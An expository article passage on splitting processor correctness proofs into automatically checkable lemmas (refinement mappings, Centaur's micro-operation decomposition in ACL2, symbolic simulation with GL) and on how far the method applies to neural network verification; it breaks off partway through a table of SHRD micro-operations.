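# Splitting a processor correctness proof into automatically checkable lemmas, and whether the method carries over to neural networks

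## What a processor proof and a network proof each establish

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that a design meets a written specification. A proof covers every input included in its statement, whereas a test shows what the design does on one input. In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct by breaking it into single instructions, proving a lemma about each and combining the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that proofs of programs still follow that pattern.

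Processor makers have a financial reason to care about correctness. Manolios's *Refinement and Theorem Proving* reports that the division bug in Intel's 1994 Pentium cost the company $475 million, and a chip is much harder to correct after sale than software. More recently, researchers have applied similar tools to neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. Much of the method carries over, but the finished proofs establish different things, and the reason is easier to see by starting with a single processor instruction.

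### The instruction set and the machine beneath it

Manolios defines a small teaching machine that has the instruction `add rb ra ra`. Registers are named storage cells inside the processor. This instruction adds the value in register ra to itself and puts the sum in register rb. If both registers hold 1 beforehand, ra still holds 1 afterwards and rb holds 2. The instruction also adds one to the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.

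The registers, the program counter and the memory make up the programmer-visible state. An instruction set architecture (ISA) describes how bytes in memory decode into instructions and what each instruction does to that state. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) describes proofs about the x86 processors of Centaur Technology, a Texas chip designer. In the paper, an ISA model consists of a type for the state and an update function, which takes the current state and returns the state after one instruction. For the add above, the update function changes rb and the program counter and leaves everything else alone. Writing such a model for x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, is a large job because one instruction can take from 1 to 15 bytes and Centaur's models recognise around 3,400 instruction variants.

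The ISA is independent of any particular chip. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, used "architecture" to mean a system as the programmer sees it, distinct from its data flow, logic design and physical construction. IBM needed the distinction because it was announcing six models at once, whose performance varied fifty-fold, and a valid program had to run on any model with enough storage and the right devices. The programming manual defined which programs were valid. It also identified certain results of exceptional or invalid operations that no program should depend on, and the models could differ in those results.

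A microarchitecture is the internal organisation by which one chip carries out its instruction set. The teaching machine has a three-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line. The "fetch" stage brings the instruction in from memory, "set-up" reads the source registers, and "write" computes the sum and stores it. Suppose the next instruction is `add ra rb ra`, which adds rb and ra and puts the sum in ra. The table shows both instructions moving through the pipeline and the state of each machine at every clock tick. It omits the pipelined machine's program counter from clock 4 onward because the value depends on later instructions.

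| Clock | First add | Second add | Pipelined machine | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | counter 0, ra 1, rb 1 | counter 0, ra 1, rb 1 |
| 1 | fetch | | counter 1, ra 1, rb 1 | counter 1, ra 1, rb 2 |
| 2 | set-up | fetch | counter 2, ra 1, rb 1 | counter 2, ra 3, rb 2 |
| 3 | write | stall | counter 2, ra 1, rb 2 | |
| 4 | | set-up | ra 1, rb 2 | |
| 5 | | write | ra 3, rb 2 | |

The second add stalls for a cycle because it needs rb, and the first add has not yet written it.

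Processors for complicated instruction sets such as x86 generally translate each instruction into simpler internal steps called micro-operations, or uops. For a simple instruction, the hardware looks up a fixed sequence of uops in a table. For a more complex one, it runs a program from microcode, a collection of small uop programs with branches and loops, usually stored in read-only memory on the chip. Engineers write all of this hardware as a register-transfer level (RTL) design, which is source code in a language such as SystemVerilog that describes how the chip's signals and registers change from one clock cycle to the next. In a processor proof, the RTL design is the implementation and the ISA is the specification.

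### Correctness as a commuting diagram

A proof needs a way to translate a state of the pipelined machine, including its half-finished instructions, into an ISA state. Comparing the two machines cycle by cycle can show a mismatch even when the pipelined machine is correct. At clock 1, for example, rb already holds 2 in the ISA but still holds 1 in the pipelined machine.

In 1994 Burch and Dill, in *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, found a translation that the processor itself could supply. Almost every processor has an input setting that lets the instructions in the pipeline continue while no new ones enter. Holding that setting for enough cycles empties, or flushes, the pipeline. After the flush one discards every part of the state that a programmer cannot see, and an ISA state remains. The correctness condition is that two routes through the following diagram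 always end in the same place:

```
machine state ---- one clock cycle ----> next machine state
      |                                         |
  translate                                 translate
      |                                         |
      v                                         v
  ISA state ------ one instruction ----->  next ISA state
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. As an equation, for every machine state q,

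translate(machine-step(q)) = ISA-step(translate(q)).

For example, at clock 1 of the pipelined machine, the first add is in the pipeline and both registers hold 1. The path across the top runs one cycle, which brings in the second add, and then flushes the pipeline, which completes both adds and leaves the counter at 2 and the registers at 3 and 2. The other path flushes first, which completes only the first add and leaves the counter at 1 and the registers at 1 and 2. One ISA step then executes the second add, which again gives a counter of 2 and registers of 3 and 2.

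The plain equation fails at clock 2 because of the stall. No new instruction enters during that cycle, so the machine states before and after it translate to the same ISA state, and the ISA should take no step. Hosabettu, Srivas and Gopalakrishnan, in *Decomposing the Proof of Correctness of Pipelined Microprocessors*, therefore let the ISA take zero, one or several steps per clock cycle, and a user-defined function of the machine state gives the number. They also require a proof that this function does not always return zero, because otherwise a processor that stalled forever would count as correct.

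Because the condition covers a single cycle from an arbitrary state, induction extends it to runs of any length. However, the condition may fail from impossible states. In an example from Manolios, a pipeline holds an add instruction when memory contains none, and the two routes need not agree from that state. In such cases, the verifier restricts the claim to a smaller set of states and proves that the machine, once inside that set, never leaves it.

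### Refinement, and why it lets a proof be divided

The commuting diagram is a special case of refinement, a relation between two descriptions of a system. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) defines a lower-level description as implementing a higher-level one when the higher-level description allows every externally visible behaviour of the lower-level one. The reverse isn't required. This suits an instruction set that leaves some results open, because a chip must produce only results that the ISA permits but need not produce all of them.

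A behaviour here is a sequence of states, possibly infinite, and reasoning about infinite sequences is hard. A refinement mapping avoids most of that reasoning. It is a function from implementation states to specification states that turns each implementation step into either a specification step or no visible change. If the specification is a queue and the implementation is an array, the mapping takes each state of the array to the queue elements it represents. Some correct implementations have no such mapping, but Abadi and Lamport prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding bookkeeping variables that don't affect the visible behaviour makes one possible.

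Steps with no visible change are called stuttering, and a pipeline produces many of them. Instead of flushing, Manolios uses a translation that discards unfinished instructions and moves the counter back to the next instruction due to finish. With each state written as (counter; ra, rb), the six pipelined states in the table become (0; 1, 1) three times, (1; 1, 2) twice and (2; 3, 2) once. Removing the repeats leaves the ISA column.

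Published proofs use different definitions of refinement, so anyone judging a proof should check which one it uses. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, define refinement over finite sequences of interactions. This guarantees safety, which means the processor never does anything the ISA forbids, but not liveness properties, such as every instruction eventually finishing. Manolios's relation works in both directions and permits only finite stuttering, so it also rules out deadlock.

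Refinement has two properties that make a large proof possible in pieces. Write M ⊑ S for "M refines S".

- **Chaining.** If M₁ ⊑ M₂ and M₂ ⊑ M₃, then M₁ ⊑ M₃. A proof can pass through intermediate models, each a little closer to the ISA.
- **Replacement.** If M ⊑ S, then C[M] ⊑ C[S], where C[ ] is a larger system with a slot for the component. Once a component has its proof, the rest of the argument can use the component's specification in place of its design.

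Lee and Kang rely on both. Their processor has several cores sharing a memory, and each core may execute instructions out of program order to save time. Their specification, a model of the RISC-V instruction set, executes one instruction at a time in order. Between the two, they define a simple core that also executes one instruction at a time, and they prove that the real core refines it, using one more intermediate model. Replacement then lets them swap every real core in the system for a simple one, and a separate proof shows that the simplified system refines RISC-V. They can therefore reason about reordered execution within a single core, and about interference between cores without considering pipelines.

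The theorem holds for any program and any number of cores. However, it models memory abstractly, without caches, and the core omits some features of commercial designs, such as starting several instructions in one cycle. The two researchers designed the initial specifications, the invariants and the implementation, and language-model agents wrote most of the proofs.

The chain can also include proofs about software. Manolios points out that once a pipelined machine refines its ISA, one can prove a program correct on the ISA, which has no pipeline, and any property proved about the programmer-visible state also holds on the pipelined machine.

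### Three tools

A theorem prover is a program that lets people or software build proofs and checks every step. Centaur uses ACL2, which is both a programming language and a logic, so engineers can run a processor model as a simulator and also prove theorems about it.

Symbolic simulation runs a design on variables instead of fixed values. If ra holds the variable a, then `add rb ra ra` leaves a + a in rb, and that one run covers every number ra can hold.

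A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, one built from true-or-false variables, and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. To prove that a circuit matches its specification, an engineer uses the solver to look for an input on which the two differ. If the solver shows that there is none, the circuit matches its specification on every input. For an operation on two 64-bit numbers, that covers 2¹²⁸ pairs of operands, far more than anyone could test.

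### What a network query asks

A trained neural network is also something definite enough to prove theorems about. Mathematically it is a function f that takes a list of n real numbers and returns a list of m real numbers. Albarghouthi describes it as a graph of simple operations, which designers usually arrange in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by constants, adds another constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one such unit might compute

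f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

The constants 2 and 1 are the network's weights (strictly, the added constant is a "bias"). A large network has millions or billions of weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets them by adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Once training stops, the weights determine f completely.

The usual verification query has a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs, and it claims:

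for every x satisfying P, f(x) satisfies Q.

For the one-unit network, let P be the condition that x lies between 0 and 1. Then f(x) is always at most 3, but the claim that it is at most 2 is false, with x = 1 as a counterexample, because f(1) = 3. Albarghouthi takes a more serious query from work on a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the network's score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500.

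Verification tools search for an input that violates the property, much as an engineer does with a SAT solver. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard language for these queries. Given a query, the tool checks whether any input makes all of its assertions true. To prove a property, the user asserts P together with the negation of Q. An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves the property, and a satisfying input is a counterexample. Roy and colleagues also hold that a query should constrain the function a network computes and not the details of the file that stores it, which is close to IBM's distinction between architecture and implementation.

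The processor condition has the same form. For every machine state satisfying P, the translated next state must equal the one the ISA gives. Q is therefore an equation that allows one correct answer for each input, except where the ISA leaves the result open. In most network queries, Q is an inequality or a restriction on the choice of output, and many different functions satisfy it. For example, a network that returned 0 for every x would also pass the query "f(x) is at most 3". A proof of such a query is sound and may matter a great deal for safety, but it does not establish that the network performs its intended task correctly.

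The logic allows a stronger query. Given a reference function g that returned the correct output for every input, Q could require f(x) to equal g(x), or to lie within a small tolerance of it. The diagram would be simpler than for a processor, since an ordinary layered network has no half-finished instructions to flush. But g is hard to find. Albarghouthi calls proving this kind of correctness "an unrealistic task" in deep learning, because nobody can mathematically define correct cat recognition or correct translation from English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Training examples exist before the network does, but they give the correct output only for the inputs they contain.

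IBM's six models all had to implement one architecture, and Centaur's engineers had to implement an instruction set that several companies had been building chips for over decades. In both cases the specification existed before the chip and independently of it, so the chip could fail to meet it. What could serve as such a specification for a neural network?

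## Splitting the processor proof at the micro-operations

Chip makers start with a specification, but comparing a whole processor with it in one step is unmanageable. An x86 processor decodes each instruction, translates it into micro-operations (uops) and executes them, using a complicated block of hardware for each job. Earlier researchers had verified such blocks one at a time. In December 2019 Goel and colleagues described how Centaur divided the proof at the uops and verified all the blocks inside one theorem prover, ACL2, so that the separate results combine into a theorem about a whole instruction.

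### Two models of the same machine

The state of Centaur's x86 model consists of an instruction pointer (the x86 name for the program counter), configuration registers that set the mode of operation, data registers and memory. To carry out one instruction, the model applies four functions in turn:

1. Fetch reads bytes from memory at the instruction pointer.
2. Decode turns the bytes into an instruction. If they are ill-formed, or the instruction is illegal in the current configuration, it returns an exception instead.
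3. Execute computes the results and any exceptions that arise on the way. The results include side effects, such as setting the zero flag when a decrement instruction reaches zero.
4. Update writes the results, or the effects of an exception, into the state.

The microcode model describes the machine one level down, where each step is one uop. Its state extends the x86 state with internal registers that only uops use. The uops for an instruction can come from two places. The translator emits a short sequence called the prelude, and for a complicated instruction the prelude leads into a routine in the microcode ROM. The model's program counter therefore contains the rest of the prelude, a ROM address and some settings that fill in details of the uops. The whole sequence for one instruction is called a micro-program, and a special address marks its end.

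A step of this model consists of five functions, which Centaur obtained in different ways:

| Function | What it does | Source of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Get the uop | Takes the next uop from the prelude or the ROM | RTL of the translator and the microcode sequencer |
| Fetch data | Reads the operands from registers and memory | Hand-written, with no proof against the RTL |
| Execute | Computes the result of the uop | Hand-written, with a proof against the RTL |
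| Next address | Moves along the prelude or, after any branch, to the next ROM address | RTL of the microcode sequencer |
| Update | Stores the result in registers and memory | Hand-written, with no proof against the RTL |

### Three lemmas and how they compose

Centaur's tools turn each block of SystemVerilog into an ACL2 function that maps its inputs to its outputs. In the formulas below, a name ending in "RTL" stands for such a function. The formulas leave out the conversions that set the design's input signals and read the answer from its outputs.

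The decoding lemma covers every sequence of bytes and every configuration. The decoder must return the same instruction, or the same exception, as the x86 model:

decode-RTL(bytes, config) = x86-decode(bytes, config)

The lemma for translation and microcode covers every valid instruction and every state. Running the micro-program to its end must give the results that the x86 model computes directly:

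run-uops(instruction, state) = x86-exec(instruction, state)

Here run-uops passes the instruction through the translator's RTL, which supplies the starting program counter. It then steps the microcode model until the program halts and extracts the results.

The execution lemma covers every uop that the scheduler can send to an execution unit, with every possible operand. The circuit must compute what the uop's specification gives:

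exec-RTL(uop, data, config) = uop-spec(uop, data, config)

Together the lemmas establish single-instruction correctness, which states that for any bytes and any state the hardware and the x86 model produce the same exceptions and results. On the hardware side of this theorem, the real circuits compute each uop. The decoding lemma ensures that both sides start with the same instruction, and the rest follows in two steps:

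```
run-uops, with exec-RTL computing each uop
    = run-uops, with uop-spec computing each uop    (execution lemma)
    = x86-exec                                      (microcode lemma)
```

The middle line is an instance of the replacement property of refinement.

The theorem in Goel and Sumners' *Using x86isa for Microcode Verification* assumes that the processor starts in a clean or flushed state, whereas Burch and Dill's commuting diagram must also hold when the pipeline contains half-finished instructions. This assumption lets the proof treat the processor as one function from an initial state to a final one, even though it takes many clock cycles, and the proof needs few invariants. It also means that the theorem does not cover interactions between neighbouring instructions.

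The execution lemma is less restrictive and allows several uops in the pipeline at once. It assumes only that the scheduler never starts uops whose results would collide. For example, a four-cycle uop and a three-cycle uop started one cycle later on the same unit would both finish in the same cycle.

### The uop specification as the pivot

Two of the lemmas use the uop specification. The execution lemma states that the circuit meets the specification, and the microcode lemma uses the specification in place of the circuit, as part of the implementation. The proof can be split here because the uop is an internal interface, a point inside a system where the values passing through have a stated meaning. By the time a uop reaches an execution unit, it consists of an operation, operand sizes and operand values. The specification of the AND uop, for example, truncates two operands to the source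 size, takes their bitwise AND and truncates the result to the destination size. It doesn't depend on where the operands came from or where the result will go.

Dividing the proof at the uops saves a lot of work because many micro-programs use the same ones. A single micro-program can also repeat a uop, as the one for SHRD, a shift instruction, does with AND. Centaur had to analyse each uop's circuit only once, and the instruction proofs could then use a few lines of specification instead of the circuit. On its most recent project, the team had proved the execution lemma for about 600 uops.

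Using the same uop specification in both lemmas also helps catch errors in it. If an engineer misunderstands a uop and writes a specification with the same error as the circuit, the execution lemma can still be proved, but the microcode lemma should fail for x86 instructions that depend on the correct behaviour. An error would survive both checks only if it were harmless to every verified instruction.

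Centaur developed the idea some years before the full framework. Earlier work on verifying low-level code generally relied on an abstract machine that nobody had proved to match the hardware. In *Microcode Verification* (2014), Davis, Slobodova and Swords instead defined what microcode does using the specifications that Centaur had already proved against its execution units. They called other parts of their model "contrived". For example, reading a register takes one simple operation in the model, while in the processor it involves register renaming, forwarding between units and a reorder buffer. They built the model so that proved parts could replace unproved ones as more proofs became available. The 2019 framework added the prelude uops and the decoder, and compared the results with a general x86 model.

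### A translator without a specification

Centaur never wrote separate specifications for the translator or the microcode sequencer, so no lemma compares either block with one. *Robustness of formal verification of x86 microprocessors* (Slobodova, Swords and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a specification would have been as complex as the design, would have kept changing and would have been impossible to maintain. The paper instead describes an "implicit specification", in which the RTL of these blocks runs symbolically inside the microcode model and the microcode lemma must hold for whatever uops they produce.

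The model can contain part of the design under test without making the proof circular, because the RTL is on the implementation side of the equation. The other side is the x86 model, which Centaur did not derive from the chip. If the translator emits a subtraction where the instruction calls for an addition, running its RTL reproduces the mistake, and the final result differs from the x86 model's. No one has to specify which uops the translator should have chosen. Several sequences may be correct, and Centaur's microcode programmers often choose an unexpected one because it runs faster.

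Goel and colleagues report bugs that support this reasoning. In some micro-programs, a uop had "don't care" as a source where it needed the value 0. One variant of a vector instruction ignored the mask register that selects which elements to process. Proofs about individual uops could not have exposed either fault, because each uop met its own specification.

The approach has two drawbacks. When the microcode lemma fails, the fault may lie in the translator, the sequencer, the ROM program or a specification, and an engineer must find out which. The RTL functions also make symbolic simulation harder than a simple hand-written model would.

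### Dividing the lemmas further

Each lemma still covers far too many cases for one solver run. Centaur organises the cases with a table, inst.lst, which lists each instruction's name, opcode, operands and decode-time exceptions, and the function that defines its effect. Goel and Sumners produced the first version by parsing tables in Intel's manuals. The decoding lemma is split by how the bytes parse, then by prefixes and configuration. The microcode lemma is split by instruction and the execution lemma by uop, with further cases for difficult inputs. A separate check shows that bytes matching no table entry cause an illegal-instruction exception.

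Long microcode routines also have to be divided, and Davis and colleagues cut them into blocks. For each block, the user supplies a starting address, a precondition on the state and a specification of how the state changes. One routine in their paper uses a loop to fill an area of memory with zeros. Each pass stores a zero, moves the address forward by eight bytes and reduces a counter by one. The user proves one block for an ordinary pass and another for the last pass, when the counter is 1. Induction then gives a theorem about the whole loop, which lets larger proofs treat the loop as a single step. A routine of 54 instructions that divides a 128-bit number by a 64-bit one took 11 blocks, five for stretches of code and the rest mainly to combine them. A decompression routine of about 800 lines took roughly 50 blocks.

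Several variants of an instruction often share one ROM routine, so proving the routine once as a separate lemma would avoid repeated work. But the engineers would then have to write down the routine's preconditions, which may change with the design. Goel and colleagues usually leave a routine whole if the automatic tools can handle it, and divide it if it needs interactive proof.

They had nearly finished verifying the decoder and the execution units by December 2019. They had proved single-instruction correctness for "only a small subset" of the roughly 3,400 instruction variants, and they don't say how many. So even after all the uop proofs are complete, most of the work on the microcode lemma remains, and it has to be done one instruction at a time.

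### Dividing by unfinished instruction

Centaur splits the proof along the path of one instruction through the hardware. This suits a processor that is hard to verify because of its decoding, microcode and arithmetic, but it does not help with instructions that overlap in a pipeline. Hosabettu and colleagues address that problem by splitting the commuting diagram.

Their simplest example is a pipeline with four stages: fetch, decode, execute and write-back. At any time it can hold three unfinished instructions, and the user writes a completion function for each. This function takes a machine state and returns the state as it would be with that instruction finished. Let C₁ complete the oldest instruction, C₂ the next and C₃ the youngest. Applying them in program order gives the same translation to an ISA state that Burch and Dill obtain by flushing:

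translate(q) = C₃(C₂(C₁(q)))

If step(q) is the machine state one clock cycle after q, the proof consists of four conditions, in which "=" means that the registers hold the same values:

```
step(q)              = C₁(q)
C₁(step(q))          = C₂(C₁(q))
C₂(C₁(step(q)))      = C₃(C₂(C₁(q)))
C₃(C₂(C₁(step(q))))  = ISA-step(C₃(C₂(C₁(q))))
```

The last line is the full commuting diagram, and the others are steps towards it. In one clock cycle the oldest instruction writes its result, so the registers should then match those that C₁ produces, which is the first line. The same cycle moves the next instruction into the last position, so completing it should have the same effect as completing the two oldest instructions from the starting state, which is the second line. The proof of each line uses the lines above to simplify its expressions.

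Flushing produces one very large expression for a deep pipeline, and a counterexample may involve every variable in the machine. Completion functions keep the expressions small and let a failure be traced to one stage. They also work when the number of cycles an instruction will take isn't known in advance, because a completion function describes only the effect of finishing the instruction, not the steps the processor takes to finish it. However, completion functions have to be written by hand. Hosabettu and colleagues argue that designers already understand them well, and their proof for a small processor with out-of-order execution took less than two person-weeks. A mistake in a completion function can make the proof fail for a correct processor, but it cannot make an incorrect processor pass.

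They also tried deriving some completion functions from the implementation, which reduced the manual work. But they warn that this amounts to verifying the implementation against itself, because the derived functions serve as specifications for the individual stages. Centaur uses the translator's RTL but avoids this problem by comparing only the final result with an independent model.

### Dividing by design feature

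Another option is to add a processor's features one at a time and prove each addition correct. Manolios and Srinivasan, in *A Complete Compositional Reasoning Framework for the Efficient Verification of Pipelined Machines*, began with a six-stage pipeline and extended it through seven more machines to a ten-stage one with an instruction queue, two caches and a write buffer. They proved that each machine refines the one before it, so by the chaining property each machine also refines the ISA. The table compares this with proving a machine against the ISA directly.

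| Machine | Direct proof against the ISA | Proof against the previous machine |
|---|---|---|
| Six-stage pipeline | 18 seconds | 18 seconds (against the ISA) |
| Adds a pipelined fetch | 165 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Completes the instruction queue | 6,817 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Adds an instruction cache | 8,733 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Adds a data cache | solver failed | 0.16 seconds |
| Adds a write buffer | solver failed | 0.26 seconds |

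The whole chain took less than 20 seconds to check. Manolios and Srinivasan found that the time depended much more on the difference between two models than on the size of either, so two complicated machines are easy to compare if they are nearly the same. Counterexamples also became easier to read. For a faulty instruction cache, the direct method gave a counterexample of 4,429 lines, while the relevant link in the chain gave one of 390 lines.

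The translations between neighbouring machines in the chain keep most of the pipeline and remove only what is new. Flushing is a poor way to compare these machines, because one would have to flush both and might as well compare each with the ISA. For example, the translation from the machine with an instruction cache to the one without ignores the cache. This works only if every valid cache entry agrees with memory, which the user must state and prove as an invariant. The few invariants in the chain took less than a day to define.

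In these abstract machines, however, the arithmetic unit is an uninterpreted function, a symbol with no definition. The solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The proof therefore shows that the pipeline delivers the right operands to the right place, but it does not show that the unit adds correctly.

*A Framework for Verifying Bit-Level Pipelined Machines*, by Manolios and Srinivasan, connects this kind of model to actual bits through a chain of proofs that uses two tools. The machine it verifies has seven stages and implements 593 instructions. ACL2 handles the links that change how the models represent memory and that replace bit strings with integers. UCLID, an automatic prover for abstract models, handles the link that removes the pipeline. On a simple five-stage pipeline, UCLID took three seconds and ACL2 took fifteen and a half days, but UCLID cannot express ordinary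 integer arithmetic. The proofs run in about seven minutes, and the estimates for each link add up to 15 weeks of expert work for another machine of similar complexity.

These divisions address different difficulties, so a verifier can combine them. Each requires an intermediate behavior that a person can specify without describing the whole circuit: what a uop computes, what finishing an instruction does, or how the machine would behave without its cache. A proof about a neural network could be divided in the same way only if the network had something comparable.

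### Checking the ISA model

All of these proofs rest on the ISA model at the top, and a proof can succeed without revealing a fault in that model. After defining the seven-stage machine, Manolios and Srinivasan ran a simple program on its ISA model and found three bugs. The decoder functions read each instruction's bits in reverse order, so a function that should have read bit 5 read bit 26 instead. Another function failed to signal that a load instruction changes a register, and the function that sets the status flags had its two inputs swapped. The UCLID proof could not have caught any of these bugs because it replaced the functions with uninterpreted symbols, and the pipeline and the ISA shared the same symbols.

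Comparing hardware with an independently written ISA model would expose many such errors, since the two would disagree. It would not expose an error if both were based on the same misreading of the manual, and Intel's manuals leave much room for misreading. According to Goel and Sumners, they describe x86 in about 5,000 pages, mostly in English prose, and in 2019 their opcode tables still omitted the newest vector instructions. Centaur's engineers also test their models on concrete values before attempting a proof.

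A more recent model shows how much testing can add to proof. Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, define the RISC-V instruction set in the theorem prover Rocq. They prove 131 lemmas about individual instructions, for example that an add sets the destination register to the sum and leaves the other registers unchanged. Another 60 lemmas cover encoding, including that decoding an encoded instruction returns the original. They point out that the lemmas would still hold if they had misinterpreted the RISC-V manual, because they wrote both the definitions and the lemmas.

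Kan and Ertel therefore extracted a simulator from the Rocq definitions and ran it on the official RISC-V tests for the parts of the instruction set they had modelled. The first version failed some tests, but the simulator now passes all 172 test files, which contain 3,228 cases. One failure involved csrr, an instruction that reads a control register. An assembler turns csrr into a more general instruction that reads the register and writes a value back. The manual forbids the write in this case, but the model attempted it anyway. When a test used csrr on a read-only register holding the processor core's identification number, the attempted write raised an illegal-instruction exception. They used the test results to correct both the definitions and the lemmas.

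Passing the suite rules out only the misreadings it tests for. A proof that the model agrees with a second formal model could cover every input. RISC-V has an official formal model, written in the specification language Sail. Kan and Ertel followed its structure closely, partly to make such a proof easier, but have not yet written the proof.

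## Proving the processor lemmas automatically

To prove a lemma interactively in ACL2, an engineer works out why the circuit is right and then guides the prover through the argument. Both steps can take a long time, and a change to the design may invalidate the argument. Centaur's lemmas about decoding, microcode and execution break up into thousands of smaller ones, so the team needed to prove most of them without a person working out the argument. *Bit-Blasting ACL2 Theorems* (Swords and Davis, 2011) describes GL, the tool Centaur used for this.

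GL proves finite theorems, which could in principle be settled by testing every input. Swords and Davis introduce it with a few lines of C code that count how many bits of a 32-bit number are 1. The code uses shifts, masks and a multiplication, and they admit they don't know why it works. GL proved in 0.09 seconds that the code agrees with ACL2's own counting function on every 32-bit number. Testing all 2³² numbers took 143 seconds, but this approach would be hopeless for wider numbers. GL proved the 64-bit version in 0.18 seconds and the 128-bit version in 0.58.

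### From a theorem to a Boolean formula

GL replaces each input with a symbolic object, in which Boolean expressions stand in for the bits. Swords and Davis give the example of a small number p. Its bits, starting from the lowest and ending with the sign, are

p = (1, 0, A∧B, 0)

where A and B are true-or-false variables. If both are true, p is 5, and otherwise it is 1. To add 1 to p, GL does ordinary binary addition, column by column with carries, on the expressions. The sum is q = (0, 1, A∧B, 0), which is 6 or 2.

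Now let r = (A, 0, 1, 0), which is 5 if A is true and 4 if it is false. The sum of q and r can be 6, 7 or 11. It can't be 10, even though q can be 6 and r can be 4, because q is 6 only when A is true, and r is then 5. Both numbers contain the variable A, so the simulation allows only combinations that can occur.

For a more complicated function, GL expands the definition until it reaches basic operations that it can simulate. If a test in the function could be true or false, GL simulates both branches and joins the results with an if-then-else.

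Davis, Hunt and colleagues (2011), in *Centaur Verification Approach*, show how a whole proof runs. Their example is a claim that spec(A, B) equals impl(A, B), where A is now an even number from 0 to 254 and B is an odd six-bit integer:

1. The user states the hypothesis about A and B and the conclusion that the two functions agree. The user also gives GL a symbolic object for each input, with nine variable bits for A, including a sign, and six for B.
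2. GL simulates the hypothesis. It finds that the lowest bit and the sign bit of A must be 0 and that the lowest bit of B must be 1, and it fixes those bits.
3. GL simulates the conclusion, which leaves one Boolean expression in the remaining bits.
4. A decision procedure determines whether that expression can be false. Any values that make it false are a counterexample.
5. ACL2 proves coverage, which means that the symbolic objects include every input that the hypothesis allows.

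Users can easily make a mistake that only the coverage proof will catch. In the bit-counting example, a 32-bit number needs 33 variable bits because GL's numbers have a sign. With 32, the variable bits reach only 2³¹ − 1, and the simulation would succeed after covering half the inputs. GL then reports that the coverage proof has failed and leaves the user with the unprovable claim that every x below 2³² is also below 2³¹.

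### Decision diagrams and SAT solvers

One of the two ways GL can represent Boolean expressions is as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart that tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order, until it reaches true or false. Identical parts of the flowchart are merged, so for a given order each Boolean function has exactly one diagram. Once GL has built diagrams for the specification and the circuit, comparing them takes almost no time.

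Building these diagrams can take a lot of computation, and how much depends on the order of the variables. In a diagram for adding two numbers, the lowest bits of both should come first, then the next bits of both, and so on. The diagram then only has to track whether there is a carry from one column to the next. If all the bits of one number come before those of the other, the diagram may need a separate path for each value of the first number. For multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially.

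The alternative is an and-inverter graph (AIG), which describes a function using only AND gates and inverters. AIGs take little computation to build and need no variable order, but the same function can have many different graphs. GL therefore sends the final expression to a SAT solver. Swords and Davis found that BDDs were faster for some problems and SAT for others, and SAT worked well enough for many of their proofs that they never looked for a good BDD variable order.

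A SAT solver is a complicated program and may contain bugs. If it returns values that make a formula true, ACL2 can check them by substitution. An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs more evidence, which the solver can provide by recording a resolution proof. The solver's input is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "x or y". Resolution derives "C or D" from "x or C" and "not x or D". If repeated steps lead to a clause with no alternatives left, the original list was contradictory. Matt Kaufmann, one of ACL2's developers, wrote a checker for these proofs in ACL2 and proved the checker correct.

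Checking makes the proofs slower. One collection of Centaur's proofs took 10 minutes without recording. With recording, solving took 25 minutes and checking took another 6. Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, in *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (2011), explain that the team generally turned checking off while developing a proof. The team also simplified AIGs with an outside program, ABC, whose results it could not check, so ACL2 tagged every theorem that relied on them.

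GL and its successor, FGL, are both written in ACL2 and proved correct there. Under GL, changing how the simulator treats an operation often meant writing a special routine and proving it sound. FGL, described in *New Rewriter Features in FGL* (Swords, 2020), lets users make many of these changes with rewrite rules, which are proved equations that the tool applies in one direction. It can also reuse what a SAT solver learned from one query in the next. In their 2021 talk, Slobodova and colleagues credited FGL, smaller AIGs and better SAT solvers with letting Centaur move from proofs about single units, such as the adder, to proofs about whole execution modules.

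### A shift instruction, uop by uop

Goel and colleagues work through the instruction SHRD ("shift right double"), which shifts a destination right by a count and fills the empty places with the lowest bits of a source. In the variant they verify, the destination is the 64-bit register RCX, the source is RDX, and the count is a byte inside the instruction.

In their example the count is 16, RCX holds 0x0123_4567_89AB_CDEF and RDX ends in 0x7788. Each digit of these hexadecimal numbers stands for four bits, so a shift by 16 moves the number in RCX four digits to the right. CDEF drops off the right end of RCX, and 7788 fills the left end.

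The table lists the uops that do this on one of Centaur's processors, except those that compute only flags. The two moves at the top come from the prelude, and the rest come from the microcode ROM. Registers whose names begin with G are internal.

| Uop | Effect | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| MOVSX G2, RCX | Copy the destination | G2 = 0x0123_4567_89AB_CDEF |
| MOVZX G3, count | Copy the count | G3 = 16 |
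| AND G3, G3, 63 | Keep the lowest six bits of the count | G3 = 16 |
| MOV G10, −1 | Set all 64 bits to 1 | G10 = 0xFFFF_FFFF_FFFF_FFFF |
| JE G3, 0 | Jump away if the count is 0 | No jump |
| SUB G5, 0, G3 | Negate the count | G5 = 0xFFFF_FFF0 |
| SHR G10, G10, G5 (conditional) | Shift right by the lowest six bits of G5, unless the count is 0 | G10 = 0xFFFF |
| AND G10, G10, 0 (conditional) | Clear G10 if the count is 0 | G10 = 0xFFFF |
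| AND G6, RDX, G10 | Keep the source bits that will move in | G6 = 0x7788 |
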